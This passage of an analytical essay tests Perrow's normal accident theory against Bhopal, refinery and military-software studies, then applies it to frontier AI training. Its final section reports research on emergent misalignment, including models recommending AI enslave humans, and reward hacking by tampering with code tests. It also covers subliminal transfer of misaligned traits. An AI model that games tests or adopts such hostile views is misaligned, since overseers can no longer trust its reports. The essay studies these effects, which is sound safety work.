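| Spare tank | Holds about 60 tonnes | Almost empty, but its gauge showed 20 percent full; nobody opened the valve | Defeated by an interaction with a faulty gauge |
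| Siren | Warns staff and neighbors | Public siren turned off after five minutes, then on again at about 2:30 | Worked, but procedure called for turning it off |

The scrubber might have failed even in perfect condition. The release averaged about 14 tonnes an hour, and the scrubber could neutralize only eight. JPT estimates that the gas flowed at four to five times the design rate. Ayres and Rohatgi believe that lighting the flare would have caused a violent explosion, but Macleod thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm, or possibly prevented it.

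Refrigeration is different because it would have acted before the runaway began. Ayres and Rohatgi report that MIC forms trimer up to 200 times faster at 25 °C than at 0 °C. A cold tank would probably have given the crew more time to act, and a working alarm would have alerted them to the need. *Bhopal and the Global Movement on Process Safety* (Gupta, 2004) adds that the refrigeration unit was too small to stop a runaway once it had started.

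Accounts differ on why managers turned the refrigeration off. Gupta says they wanted to save about $20 a day in electricity, and most sources date the decision to June 1984. Bloch and Jung date it to January 1982, three days after a seal shattered on the pump that circulated MIC through the cooling unit, injuring about 25 workers. They say managers wanted to protect the staff from further leaks. If so, the shutdown would be a good example of Perrow's claim that safety measures can create new dangers. If the motive was to save money, the case looks more like ordinary neglect.

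### Did the failures interact?

Failures interact only if one changes what another part does or what people can see of that part. A long list of failures does not by itself show this. At Bhopal, the flare was disconnected and the scrubber was idle, but neither fault changed the effect of the other.

One of the two design features usually cited as evidence for a hidden interaction is a mismatch in pressures. Gupta notes that the scrubber could take at most 15 psi, while the disc that released gas toward it burst only at 40 psi. An emergency that required the scrubber could therefore also overwhelm it. This evidence is suggestive but limited. Gas loses pressure as it passes through a valve and a long pipe, so the scrubber would not necessarily have received the full 40 psi. An engineer could also have found the mismatch by comparing two numbers, as with the relief valve and temporary pipe at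 Flixborough.

The other feature is the jumper line, a pipe added after the plant was built to connect the relief valve vent header to the process vent header. The two headers had separate jobs, but the jumper line let water in one flow into the other and on to the tank. This fits Perrow's idea of complexity well because a small modification joined two subsystems, so that washing in one part of the plant could contaminate a tank far away. The jumper line matters only if the water came from the washing.

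Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace a longer chain that does not depend on the jumper.

1. Builders used ordinary carbon steel for the vent pipes because it was cheaper than stainless steel. This seemed acceptable because a constant flow of nitrogen would keep out moist air and prevent rust.
2. The pumps that should have moved MIC to the pesticide unit were apparently unreliable. Operators instead raised the pressure in the tank to at least 14 psi with nitrogen and pushed the liquid out.
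3. To build up that pressure, they had to close the tank's vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes. Moist air got in and the pipes rusted.
4. The rust turned MIC vapor into solid trimer, which clogged the pipes and kept valves from closing properly.
5. Workers began to flush out the trimer with water, bringing water into a system that had not needed it before.
6. By late October, trimer had probably damaged the seal of tank 610's own vent valve. The tank could no longer hold pressure, so operators could not empty it.

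Bloch and Vaughen think the clogged pipes also caused the distillation column to flood, which would explain the excess chloroform. They suggest that someone may have flushed the faulty valve on tank 610 directly. They inferred parts of this account from reports written decades earlier, but it explains the water, the iron, the chloroform and the leaking valves together. It also doesn't require anyone to have intended harm, because each step solved a practical problem.

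The cooling system had a similar weakness. Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), a publication from a charity that supports survivors, notes that the circulation pump fed both the refrigeration unit and the line staff could use to send contaminated MIC to the spare tank or the scrubber. This was a common-mode connection, so when managers stopped using the pump, they lost both the cooling and the means of removing contaminated MIC. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* adds that the temperature alarm was the only early warning for both pump failure and contamination. Once the loss of the pump had set off the alarm, the alarm could no longer alert staff to water entering the tank.

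The answer to the first question is therefore yes, regardless of how the water entered. The loss of refrigeration hid the reaction, and the way operators moved MIC damaged the valves that should have isolated the tank.

### Could the designers have foreseen it?

The company had described the basic hazard in writing. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (Eckerman and Børsen, 2018) quotes manuals from 1976 and 1978 in which the company warned that water would make the pressure in an MIC tank rise rapidly. It also warned about contact with iron. According to the manuals, the reaction with water might begin slowly, especially in an unstirred tank, and then become violent. Staff at Bhopal had stopped mixing the contents of tank 610 in October.

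Other warnings were more specific. In May 1982, a Union Carbide team inspected the plant and reported that workers were cleaning filters without slip blinds and that leaking valves were fairly common. The team also noted that material from the scrubber could contaminate a tank. In September 1984, a survey of Union Carbide's MIC unit in West Virginia described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank, according to another article in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*. The Bhopal plant was based on that unit's design.

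Perrow defended the crew at Three Mile Island by arguing that nobody could have picked out the relevant warning from thousands of reports. That defense is much weaker here, because the 1982 inspection concerned this plant and this maintenance job, and its findings went to the plant's managers. A year later, the Indian company said it had corrected the problems or was correcting them.

Other parts of the accident were harder to predict. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, says that runaway reactions in storage tanks had received little research, although engineers generally understood them in reactors. Ayres and Rohatgi conclude that the designers had not imagined a release of anything like this size. There is no sign that anyone had worked out the whole chain from nitrogen to rust to water. Bloch and Jung say that the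 1982 inspectors praised the plant's unconventional procedures.

The answer thus depends on how much detail a forecast has to contain. People had foreseen that water could get into a tank and cause a runaway reaction, and they knew which barrier was missing, but they had not foreseen every reason the valves would leak. If designers must predict every step, almost any accident becomes unforeseeable. A more useful test is whether they knew enough to prevent this one, and they did. Inserting the slip blind required no knowledge of how the trimer had formed, and a working refrigeration unit would have helped against water from any source.

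### Could the crew have understood it in time?

At 11 p.m. the pressure gauge on tank 610 read 10 psi, five times the reading forty minutes earlier but within the usual range of 2 to 25 psi. The range was that wide because operators regularly pressurized the tanks to move MIC. As Bloch and Jung explain, the reading looked normal for a sealed tank, but tank 610 was not sealed. Operators had been unable to pressurize it with nitrogen, and the pressure was now coming from the reaction.

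The pressure gauge was correct but still misled the operator and supervisor, much like the water level gauge at Three Mile Island. The new operator may not have known the earlier pressure reading. The temperature alarm was disconnected, and the temperature gauge in the control room could not show temperatures above 25 °C. Ayres and Rohatgi say that the operator and supervisor both assumed the instruments were faulty, which was reasonable because many of the plant's instruments were.

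The workers had other clues. Their eyes were stinging by 11:30, and by 11:45 they had found a leak and reported it. Small leaks were common, so the supervisor did not consider this one urgent. But the tank had failed to hold pressure for two days, and workers had been running water through nearby pipes. Someone who put these facts together could have suspected before midnight that water had entered the tank.

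They might not have been able to save the tank. They could have turned off the water, which ran until 12:45, and tried to move some of the MIC to the spare tank. But they had no refrigeration, and they could not cool the tank from outside because it was encased in concrete. Protecting the city would have been much easier. Macleod thinks a wet cloth over the mouth and nose might have saved many lives if residents had also known to stay indoors or to flee across the wind instead of with it.

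The answer to the third question is therefore mixed. The early stage of the reaction was hard to recognize from the control room, but much of the confusion came from a disconnected alarm and a gauge with too short a range, rather than from the process itself. The danger was obvious by about 12:15, but the public siren did not sound continuously until about 2:30.

### Competing readings

A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* presented Bhopal as confirmation of the theory. It argued that safety devices can fail or be too weak for the accident, citing the scrubber and the water curtain. The reviewer, who wrote within months of the disaster and relied on newspaper accounts, attributed the scrubber's failure to excessive gas pressure and did not mention that the scrubber had been on standby for weeks. Counting Bhopal as confirmation requires assuming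 that an overwhelmed safeguard is evidence of unforeseeable interaction, but a safeguard can also be overwhelmed because its designers planned for a smaller leak.

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick focused on the people in the plant. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) and a 2010 article on Bhopal, he argued that people in a crisis learn what is happening partly by acting, and that their actions change the crisis. This helps explain the crew's behavior in the hour after 11 p.m. A crew that blames a gauge has no reason to go out to the tank, and so never finds the evidence that would correct the mistake. Weick's account assumes that the crew still had useful choices, which is plausible for warning the city but less certain for stopping the reaction.

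Paul Shrivastava, a management scholar, drew the system's boundary much more widely in *Bhopal: Anatomy of a Crisis* (1987), which combines human, organizational and technical failures in the plant with failures outside it. Höpfl and Matilal cite his finding in *Complexity and catastrophe* that the state government knew about safety problems but feared losing a large employer. If the government and the parent company are treated as parts of the system, it has more interactions, but it also includes more people who had the information and authority to intervene, so the accident looks less inevitable.

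Höpfl and Matilal are skeptical of tidy explanations. They draw on the idea that disasters have a long incubation period, in which warning signs accumulate but do not fit what people believe about the system. They also argue that powerful organizations can make their version of events prevail over those of workers and victims. The sabotage dispute shows why this matters, since an investigator's employer may influence which failures appear in the record. But their account of the disaster is deliberately uncritical and mixes solid sources with doubtful ones, so it can't be used to settle what happened in the tank.

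### Perrow's verdict

Perrow did not regard Bhopal as a system accident. In *Accidents, Normal* he groups it with Chernobyl and the *Challenger* disaster, and says all were clearly avoidable and involved large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He nevertheless called Bhopal the most theoretically significant catastrophe for him, mainly because it showed how many conditions must coincide to kill so many people.

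Those reasons do not separate Bhopal from Three Mile Island as clearly as he suggests, since workers and managers made mistakes at Three Mile Island too. If poor management means Bhopal was not a system accident, it should at least count against his main example. He also risks protecting the theory from cases that don't fit it, because investigators can find a serious mistake behind almost any disaster once they know the outcome.

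The idle safeguards are a better reason for Perrow's verdict that Bhopal was not a system accident. At Three Mile Island, the crew did not know that the emergency pumps were blocked or that the relief valve was open. At Bhopal, staff had turned off the refrigeration, disconnected the alarm and removed part of the flare's pipe. A list of equipment out of service would have shown how little protection remained.

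JPT suggests that different people at Bhopal disabled different safeguards at different times, each relying on the others, and that perhaps no single person knew they were all unavailable. If so, the safeguards were lost through a kind of interaction, but among decisions instead of pipes and valves.

The decisions also shared causes. The plant was losing money, which encouraged managers to cut staff and maintenance. Once production had stopped, they seem to have believed the danger had largely passed, even though tens of tonnes of MIC remained. Loss Prevention Bulletin made this point in 1985. Gupta quotes the works manager's response to news of the leak: "The gas leak just can't be from my plant. The plant is shut down."

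The plant's several layers of protection appeared independent, but the same financial pressure and the same mistaken belief weakened most of them. This was a common-cause failure. An accident involving such a failure is a system accident only if designers and managers could not reasonably have found the shared cause. At Bhopal, they could have found it by asking what would protect tank 610 if water got into it that week.

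The evidence supports Perrow's classification, although "avoidable" is too broad a reason for it. Several failures interacted, and the crew struggled to recognize the first signs. But the company knew that water could cause a runaway reaction, its inspectors had found the missing slip blinds and leaking valves, and its managers knew or could easily have learned which safeguards were idle. Bhopal is best described as a component failure accident made far worse by a common-cause failure. The strongest argument for calling it a system accident is the chain from nitrogen to rust to water, which nobody seems to have recognized before the disaster. That argument holds only if breaking the chain required understanding all of it, and the 1982 inspection report suggests it did not.

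## Whether complexity and coupling predict accidents

Bhopal is one accident at one plant, so it cannot show whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. Perrow's chart cannot show it either, because he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled each system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He acknowledged this in a footnote, which *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes at length. Someone who knows that air traffic control causes few accidents, for example, may assume that it can't be very complex or tightly coupled, and only then look for evidence. Perrow saw no way to avoid this "possible circularity", because his scheme had grown out of the systems it classified. He called for tests on other systems, with more rigorous concepts.

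If Perrow did place systems this way, the chart would match the accident record even if complexity and coupling had no effect at all.

Perrow reasoned similarly about the year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail together because older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Many did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal*, he partly credits repairs made beforehand, then concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. That may be true, but he inferred the loose coupling from the absence of a disaster. If banks and power plants had failed together, he would have concluded by the same reasoning that the world was tightly coupled.

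Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think that no evidence could disprove the theory. A system that has had no accident may still have one later. An analyst can also choose a system's boundary so that an event does or does not count as a normal accident. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory, because they think society ignores its warning.

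Their point about clean records applies to the claim that a particular plant will have an accident someday. It does not apply to the claim that complex, tightly coupled plants have more system accidents than simpler plants over the same period. Researchers can test that claim, but a fair test has several requirements:

1. Raters score complexity and coupling from designs and procedures, without seeing the accident record.
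2. The systems have similar hazards. A teddy bear factory could be full of odd interactions and still never release toxic gas.
3. The sample includes systems that have had no accidents. Perrow himself complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident never look at plants that had A and B without one.
4. Researchers count accidents relative to activity, such as flights or barrels of oil, and separate system accidents from component failure accidents.

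### Wolf's refineries

Oil refineries are well suited to testing normal accident theory because they handle similar materials but differ greatly in layout. Frederick Wolf, a researcher at Pacific Lutheran University, studied American refineries in several papers. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few people had tested the theory since Perrow's book appeared in 1984.

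*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf measured the complexity of refineries. He represented each refinery as a set of units, which are stages of the process, links, which are the pipes that carry raw materials, products and waste, and nodes. The nodes are the points where pipes and units connect, and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used counts of these parts and his knowledge of refining to calculate an index of the maximum number of states the refinery could be in.

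That number grows quickly. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. No one can check them all in advance, which is close to what Perrow means by interactive complexity. The index also avoids the problem in his footnote, because it doesn't use the accident record.

According to Sammarco, refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Perrow wrote that an earlier paper in this line of research, by Wolf and Berniker, measured complexity and coupling effectively, and that it supported and even extended his theory.

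The result is hard to interpret because complex refineries are usually also large. Suppose every pipe joint has the same small chance of leaking each year, and leaks never interact. A refinery with twice as many joints would have twice as many leaks and a much higher complexity index, even though Perrow's mechanism played no part. Reporting rules could add to the effect, because American companies must report releases above a fixed weight for each substance, and losing a given percentage of a substance is more likely to exceed that weight at a large site. A convincing test would compare refineries of similar size and age but different layouts.

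The outcome Wolf measured also does not match the theory. A leak from a corroded pipe is a component failure accident, but it counts as a release just as much as a runaway reaction caused by several interacting faults. Wolf's result therefore supports the broad claim that complex refineries have more trouble, but gives less support to Perrow's narrower claim that they have more system accidents.

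### Money and slack

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) also treats the availability of resources as an organizational factor in tight coupling. A refinery short of money may have fewer spare staff and parts and less time for repairs, so it has less slack. Among 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, those with scarcer resources had more reportable releases (p = .01). The p-value does not indicate how many releases a better-funded refinery would avoid.

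*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a further analysis of 70 refineries over the same years, found the same relation after controlling for complexity and coupling. It also linked resources to the Total Case Incident Rate, a standard measure of workers' injuries and illnesses relative to hours worked. But capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relation to either releases or injuries.

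Such spending may still help, despite this surprising result. Refineries with bad records may have to spend more, which would hide any benefit. Capital spending also pays for equipment, but a refinery may instead lack experienced staff or routine maintenance. With only 70 refineries, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

The finding about resources extends Perrow's theory but weakens its claim that accidents are inevitable. Wolf concludes that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions, not just from the manufacturing process. If so, two refineries with identical equipment could belong in different places on Perrow's chart, and an owner could move one of them by hiring more people. The finding also makes the theory less distinctive, because it brings it closer to the ordinary view that underfunded plants are dangerous.

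### A measure for computer systems

Wolf's index works only for refineries. Sammarco, a mining safety researcher at a US government laboratory, wanted a measure that designers could apply to computer-controlled machines before anyone wrote the software. Mines were already using driverless vehicles and automated cutting machines, and some of these machines had moved unexpectedly and injured people.

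Sammarco drew a system's requirements as a network of points and arrows. Each point is a variable, such as a sensor reading or the state of a lamp, and an arrow shows that one variable depends on another. This makes three of Perrow's features countable:

- **Common-mode connections:** the number of arrows leaving a point indicates how many other variables a fault there could disturb.
- **Multiple controls:** the number of arrows entering a point indicates how many variables affect it.
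- **Interconnectivity:** the number of independent paths through the network indicates how many ways a disturbance could travel.

By counting these at different levels of detail, Sammarco obtained 15 measures.

The test system was a simulated office lighting controller, which adjusted the lamps to the daylight and changed the lighting when the room emptied. Thirty-two volunteers carried out three sets of tasks on a more complex version and a simpler one. Half followed one order and half another, so that practice would not favor either version. After each set of tasks, they rated the system from 1 to 5 on how predictable, observable and usable it was. Sammarco discarded four people's answers because their long strings of top ratings contradicted the observers' notes.

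The median predictability rating was between 2.4 and 2.7 for the complex version and between 4.3 and 5 for the simpler one. Observability ratings differed less. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, with strengths from 0.27 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A count of independent paths had the strongest correlation.

This supports one step in Perrow's argument, that more connections make a system harder to understand. It does not show whether those connections cause accidents, because the volunteers only operated simulated lights and Sammarco did not measure coupling. The five measures also need testing on another system, because choosing the best of 15 on one set of data can make chance correlations look meaningful. Most of the volunteers had technical jobs and were expert computer users, so other people might have found the complex version even more confusing.

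### Does the chart match the accident record?

Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety as an engineering problem, argue that the chart makes wrong predictions. The chart implies that complex, tightly coupled systems should have higher accident rates than other systems, but they find that many do not. Commercial aircraft are very safe, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote. Mining, which ranks much lower on the chart, has historically been very dangerous.

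Perrow replies that mining accidents are mostly component failure accidents, while his theory is about system accidents. If a mine has 100 accidents, one of them a system accident, and a chemical plant has ten, three of them system accidents, the mine is more dangerous overall, but the plant has more system accidents, as Perrow predicts. The reply is legitimate, but it means that overall accident rates cannot confirm the theory either. Testing it requires someone to classify each accident, and as Bhopal shows, careful people can disagree. The classifiers also must not know where the system stood on Perrow's chart, or the circularity would return.

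The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, 60 years without one would still be slightly more likely than not. Perrow also expects catastrophes, such as a detonation, to be much rarer than accidents.

Perrow's chart puts "most manufacturing" in the linear, loosely coupled quarter, but it lists chemical plants separately, in the complex, tightly coupled one. He would therefore expect a high accident rate at chemical plants, provided that enough of the accidents are system accidents. Leveson and colleagues say that he ranks manufacturing low even though many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, but the example of chemical plants counts against their argument.

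Leveson and colleagues' objection to rating whole industries is stronger. Perrow classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers often choose conservative, loosely coupled designs. American nuclear plants long followed one basic design, which may have led him to mistake its features for features of nuclear power in general. The physics of a reaction is fixed, but engineers choose much of the system that controls it. Leveson and colleagues would therefore classify systems by their actual designs and distinguish kinds of coupling, such as through time, data or physical structure. That would also solve the problem in Perrow's footnote, because an engineer can examine a design without knowing its accident record.

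### Accidents in which no part fails

Perrow defines accidents in terms of failures. Leveson and colleagues object that a system can have an accident while every part works as specified. For example, when NASA's Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent, the movement produced a brief false signal. Engineers expected such signals, so the legs had not malfunctioned. The software, as its specification required, treated the signal as proof that the spacecraft had landed and shut off the engines, causing the lander to crash.

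Perrow can answer that he counts the design as a part, so the lander did have a failed part. His definition then covers the case, but if any unsafe design is a failed part, nearly every accident involves one. The case fits the idea behind interactive complexity better than it fits his wording, because the legs and the software affected each other in a way their designers had overlooked.

The objection matters in practice because a company may try to prevent accidents by making each part more reliable. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but the whole system can still cause harm even when every part does this. More reliable legs would not have saved the lander. Leveson and colleagues note that nuclear plants with Chernobyl's design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

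### High reliability theory

From the late 1980s, another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organizations that had very few accidents. These organizations ran air traffic control, electricity grids and flight operations on aircraft carriers. The researchers concluded that well-run organizations can operate hazardous systems for long periods with almost no serious accidents, a view called high reliability theory.

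Weick and colleagues listed what such organizations have in common. Their members look constantly for small failures, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. They prepare to recover from surprises, and they let the people who know most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. This last practice directly challenges Perrow's claim that no organization can easily combine central and local control. For example, an aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

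Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because breaking off a landing is almost always safe. The aircraft flies around and tries again, usually with little traffic nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An integrated chemical plant can have a similar problem, because shutting down one unit may disturb others that depend on its heat.

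Dulac and colleagues add that the organizations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers at any time on a list of just over 4,000 critical components. These waivers allowed it to launch despite unresolved problems. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow's theory.

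This argument isn't circular, because the evidence for loose coupling is the sectors and the spacing between aircraft, which anyone can check without relying on the safety record. It doesn't show whether good management could work equally well in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

The definition of a high reliability organization is also a problem. Roberts counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues point out that nearly every organization would qualify, because one can imagine a possible disaster at almost any moment in a hazardous operation. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure landing on aircraft carriers is relatively dangerous.

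The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. *Accidents, Normal* reports that high reliability theory did worse. Training was often ineffective, organizations failed to learn from accidents, and groups within them put their own interests ahead of safety. These findings are better evidence than a count of accidents, because high reliability theorists expect successful organizations to learn from their mistakes.

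Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's near misses could support either side. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a false alarm in 1979, when training data in missile-warning computers helped produce reports of a major Soviet attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Perrow's supporters can stress how close the country came to disaster, and his opponents that the alarm ended without one. The case favors high reliability theory if a check prevented disaster as its designers intended, but it favors Perrow if the outcome depended on luck.

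### How much does the theory explain?

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, uses ill-defined concepts and has little relevance to policy. He also thinks it is wrong in some crucial respects.

Perrow agrees that system accidents are rare (at most 1 percent of reported events, by his estimates for American nuclear plants) but thinks they deserve attention because one could be a catastrophe. A regulator with few inspectors might still prevent more harm by concentrating on the rest. Bhopal strengthens Hopkins's case because it was one of the worst industrial disasters in history and probably not a system accident.

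Wolf and Sammarco partly answer the complaint that Perrow's concepts are vague by showing that researchers can measure at least some of what he described. But Wolf's index applies to refineries, and Sammarco's measures cover three of Perrow's features and come from a single lighting system, so researchers could not use them to compare a refinery with an aircraft.

Hopkins goes too far on policy, because Perrow does give specific advice. He points out, for example, that nothing in engineering requires pools of spent nuclear fuel to sit on top of reactors, where one accident could affect both. But an owner could accept this advice without believing that any accident is inevitable, so its usefulness does little to support the theory's main claim.

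Hopkins also argues that adding ideas about group interests and power to the theory replaces it instead of extending it. Sagan's work, which Perrow welcomed, relies on such ideas. If accidents happen because managers protect their own departments, the explanation could apply to simple systems too. Complexity still matters if it makes such behavior more dangerous, as Perrow believes. To test this, researchers would have to compare similarly managed organizations that run systems of different complexity.

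Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) says that high reliability theory and resilience engineering have superseded Perrow's theory in safety science. Hopkins criticized all three in 2013, so this shift does not show which is right.

### Decisions made before the system was in use

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both sides focus too late in a system's life, on how people operate it, although contractors and procurement officials may have made the most important safety decisions years earlier. American military software has often followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors fix the requirements first and users test the system near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive.

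Ding examines three accidents. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The evidence partly supports each theory.

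| Accident | Complexity and coupling | Crew and organization | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | The computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number; the crew had about four minutes | Operators had little experience of the system under stress | The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had argued for this |
| Patriot | Nearby radars could create false missile tracks; one crew had about a minute to decide | Inexperienced crews relied too much on automation | Exercises had revealed trouble telling friend from foe, but nobody fixed it |
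| *McCain* | Different stations could control different propellers; the waters were crowded | The crew was tired and poorly trained | Designers chose touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment |

Many of these problems were known or predictable, so Ding argues that the accidents were not simply "normal". In the clearest example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew worse the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it.

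The *McCain* case also shows a danger in letting operators bypass procedures, a freedom that high reliability theorists often see as a strength. The commander did not understand some of the ship's automatic functions, so he got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from its own development group, Kessel Run, which worked closely with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

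Ding's account can be combined with Perrow's, because a poor development process may make a system complex and hard to understand. But three accidents and one success cannot show how much the development process matters. The evacuation lasted only 17 days, and many systems built with the waterfall process may have worked safely for decades. To find out, researchers would need to rate many projects by how early users took part, without knowing which ones later had accidents.

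## Whether training and testing frontier AI is complex and tightly coupled

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, also make many safety decisions before any customer uses the product. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) applied normal accident theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* and argued that giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder to understand and more prone to normal accidents. They focused mainly on AI in operation, but the five steps for rating a chemical plant also work for training and testing, as long as the assessor rates one developer making one model.

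### The process and its boundary

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run produces or modifies a model by adjusting these numbers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and reviews updates to ChatGPT. Most developers follow roughly this sequence:

1. Staff collect data, mostly text and code, including some that earlier models wrote.
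2. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in the data.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers from people or existing models.
4. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model.
5. Safety training uses more examples and scored attempts to teach the model, for instance, to refuse dangerous requests. It often overlaps with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
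6. In evaluation, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and managers decide whether to release it.

Along the way, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model to which they can return.

A sensible boundary includes these six stages and the people who run them, and ends at release, so the rating doesn't depend on how many customers use the model. Earlier models are harder to place. If an earlier model writes training data or scores answers, it counts as an outside supply with a narrow boundary, like a delivery of chemicals, while a wider boundary includes the model and whatever went wrong in its training.

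The main loss to avoid is the developer approving a model with a dangerous trait nobody has noticed. A second is a model harming outsiders while the developer is still testing it.

### Perrow's features of complexity

| Feature | In training and testing |
|---|---|
| Proximity | All of a model's skills and habits depend on the same parameters |
| Common-mode connections | One model may write data, score answers and monitor related models |
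| Interconnected subsystems | A monitor's verdicts may become part of the training score |
| Limited substitutions | A developer may have only one model good enough to act as grader |
| Feedback loops | New models learn from the output of older ones |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Several scores push the same model in different directions |
| Indirect information | Staff infer a model's traits from samples of its behavior |
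| Limited understanding | Nobody can reliably predict every trait that a change in training will produce |

Limited substitutions is the weakest match, because developers can often replace a grader or a data set. The evidence for several of the other characteristics comes from controlled experiments, which helps avoid the circularity Perrow worried about.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to change one behavior can also change others that use the same parameters, much as a fire in a chemical plant can damage whatever is next to it. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

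In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, including recommendations that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

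Two comparison models stayed normal. One had trained on secure code. The other had trained on the same kind of flawed code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws for a computer security class. An engineer who inspected only the code therefore could not have told which of the two sets of flawed code was harmful.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other data, such as bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

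In these experiments, people chose harmful examples on purpose, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by accident if it rewards cheating. A model is "reward hacking" when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about such hacks and then trained it on the company's real coding tasks. Soon after the model began to cheat in more than 2 percent of attempts, its behavior got worse on all six tests of misalignment. Its behavior did not get worse in a comparison run with a penalty for cheating.

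*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with open models and tools. The models consistently learned to cheat, and some then behaved very badly on some tests, but the rates of bad behavior were neither high nor consistent across all the tests. The interaction seems real, but developers can't yet predict when it will occur or how strong it will be. This is closer to Perrow's idea of limited understanding than to a well-known hazard that someone ignored.

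Emergent misalignment can be easy to undo once someone has noticed it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behavior.

### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass traits to one another through data that has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

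The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let d be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J × d. Training the student to close that gap moves its parameters in the direction Jᵀ × J × d. The overlap (dot product) between this direction and d is |J × d|², which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore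 never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers.

A shared base model acts as a common-mode connection. If a developer uses one base model both to write training data and as the starting point for new models, a flaw can pass through the data to the new models, and staff who read the data will see nothing wrong. This is a better example of a hidden interaction than anything in the tank at Bhopal, because the company had warned about water in its own manuals.

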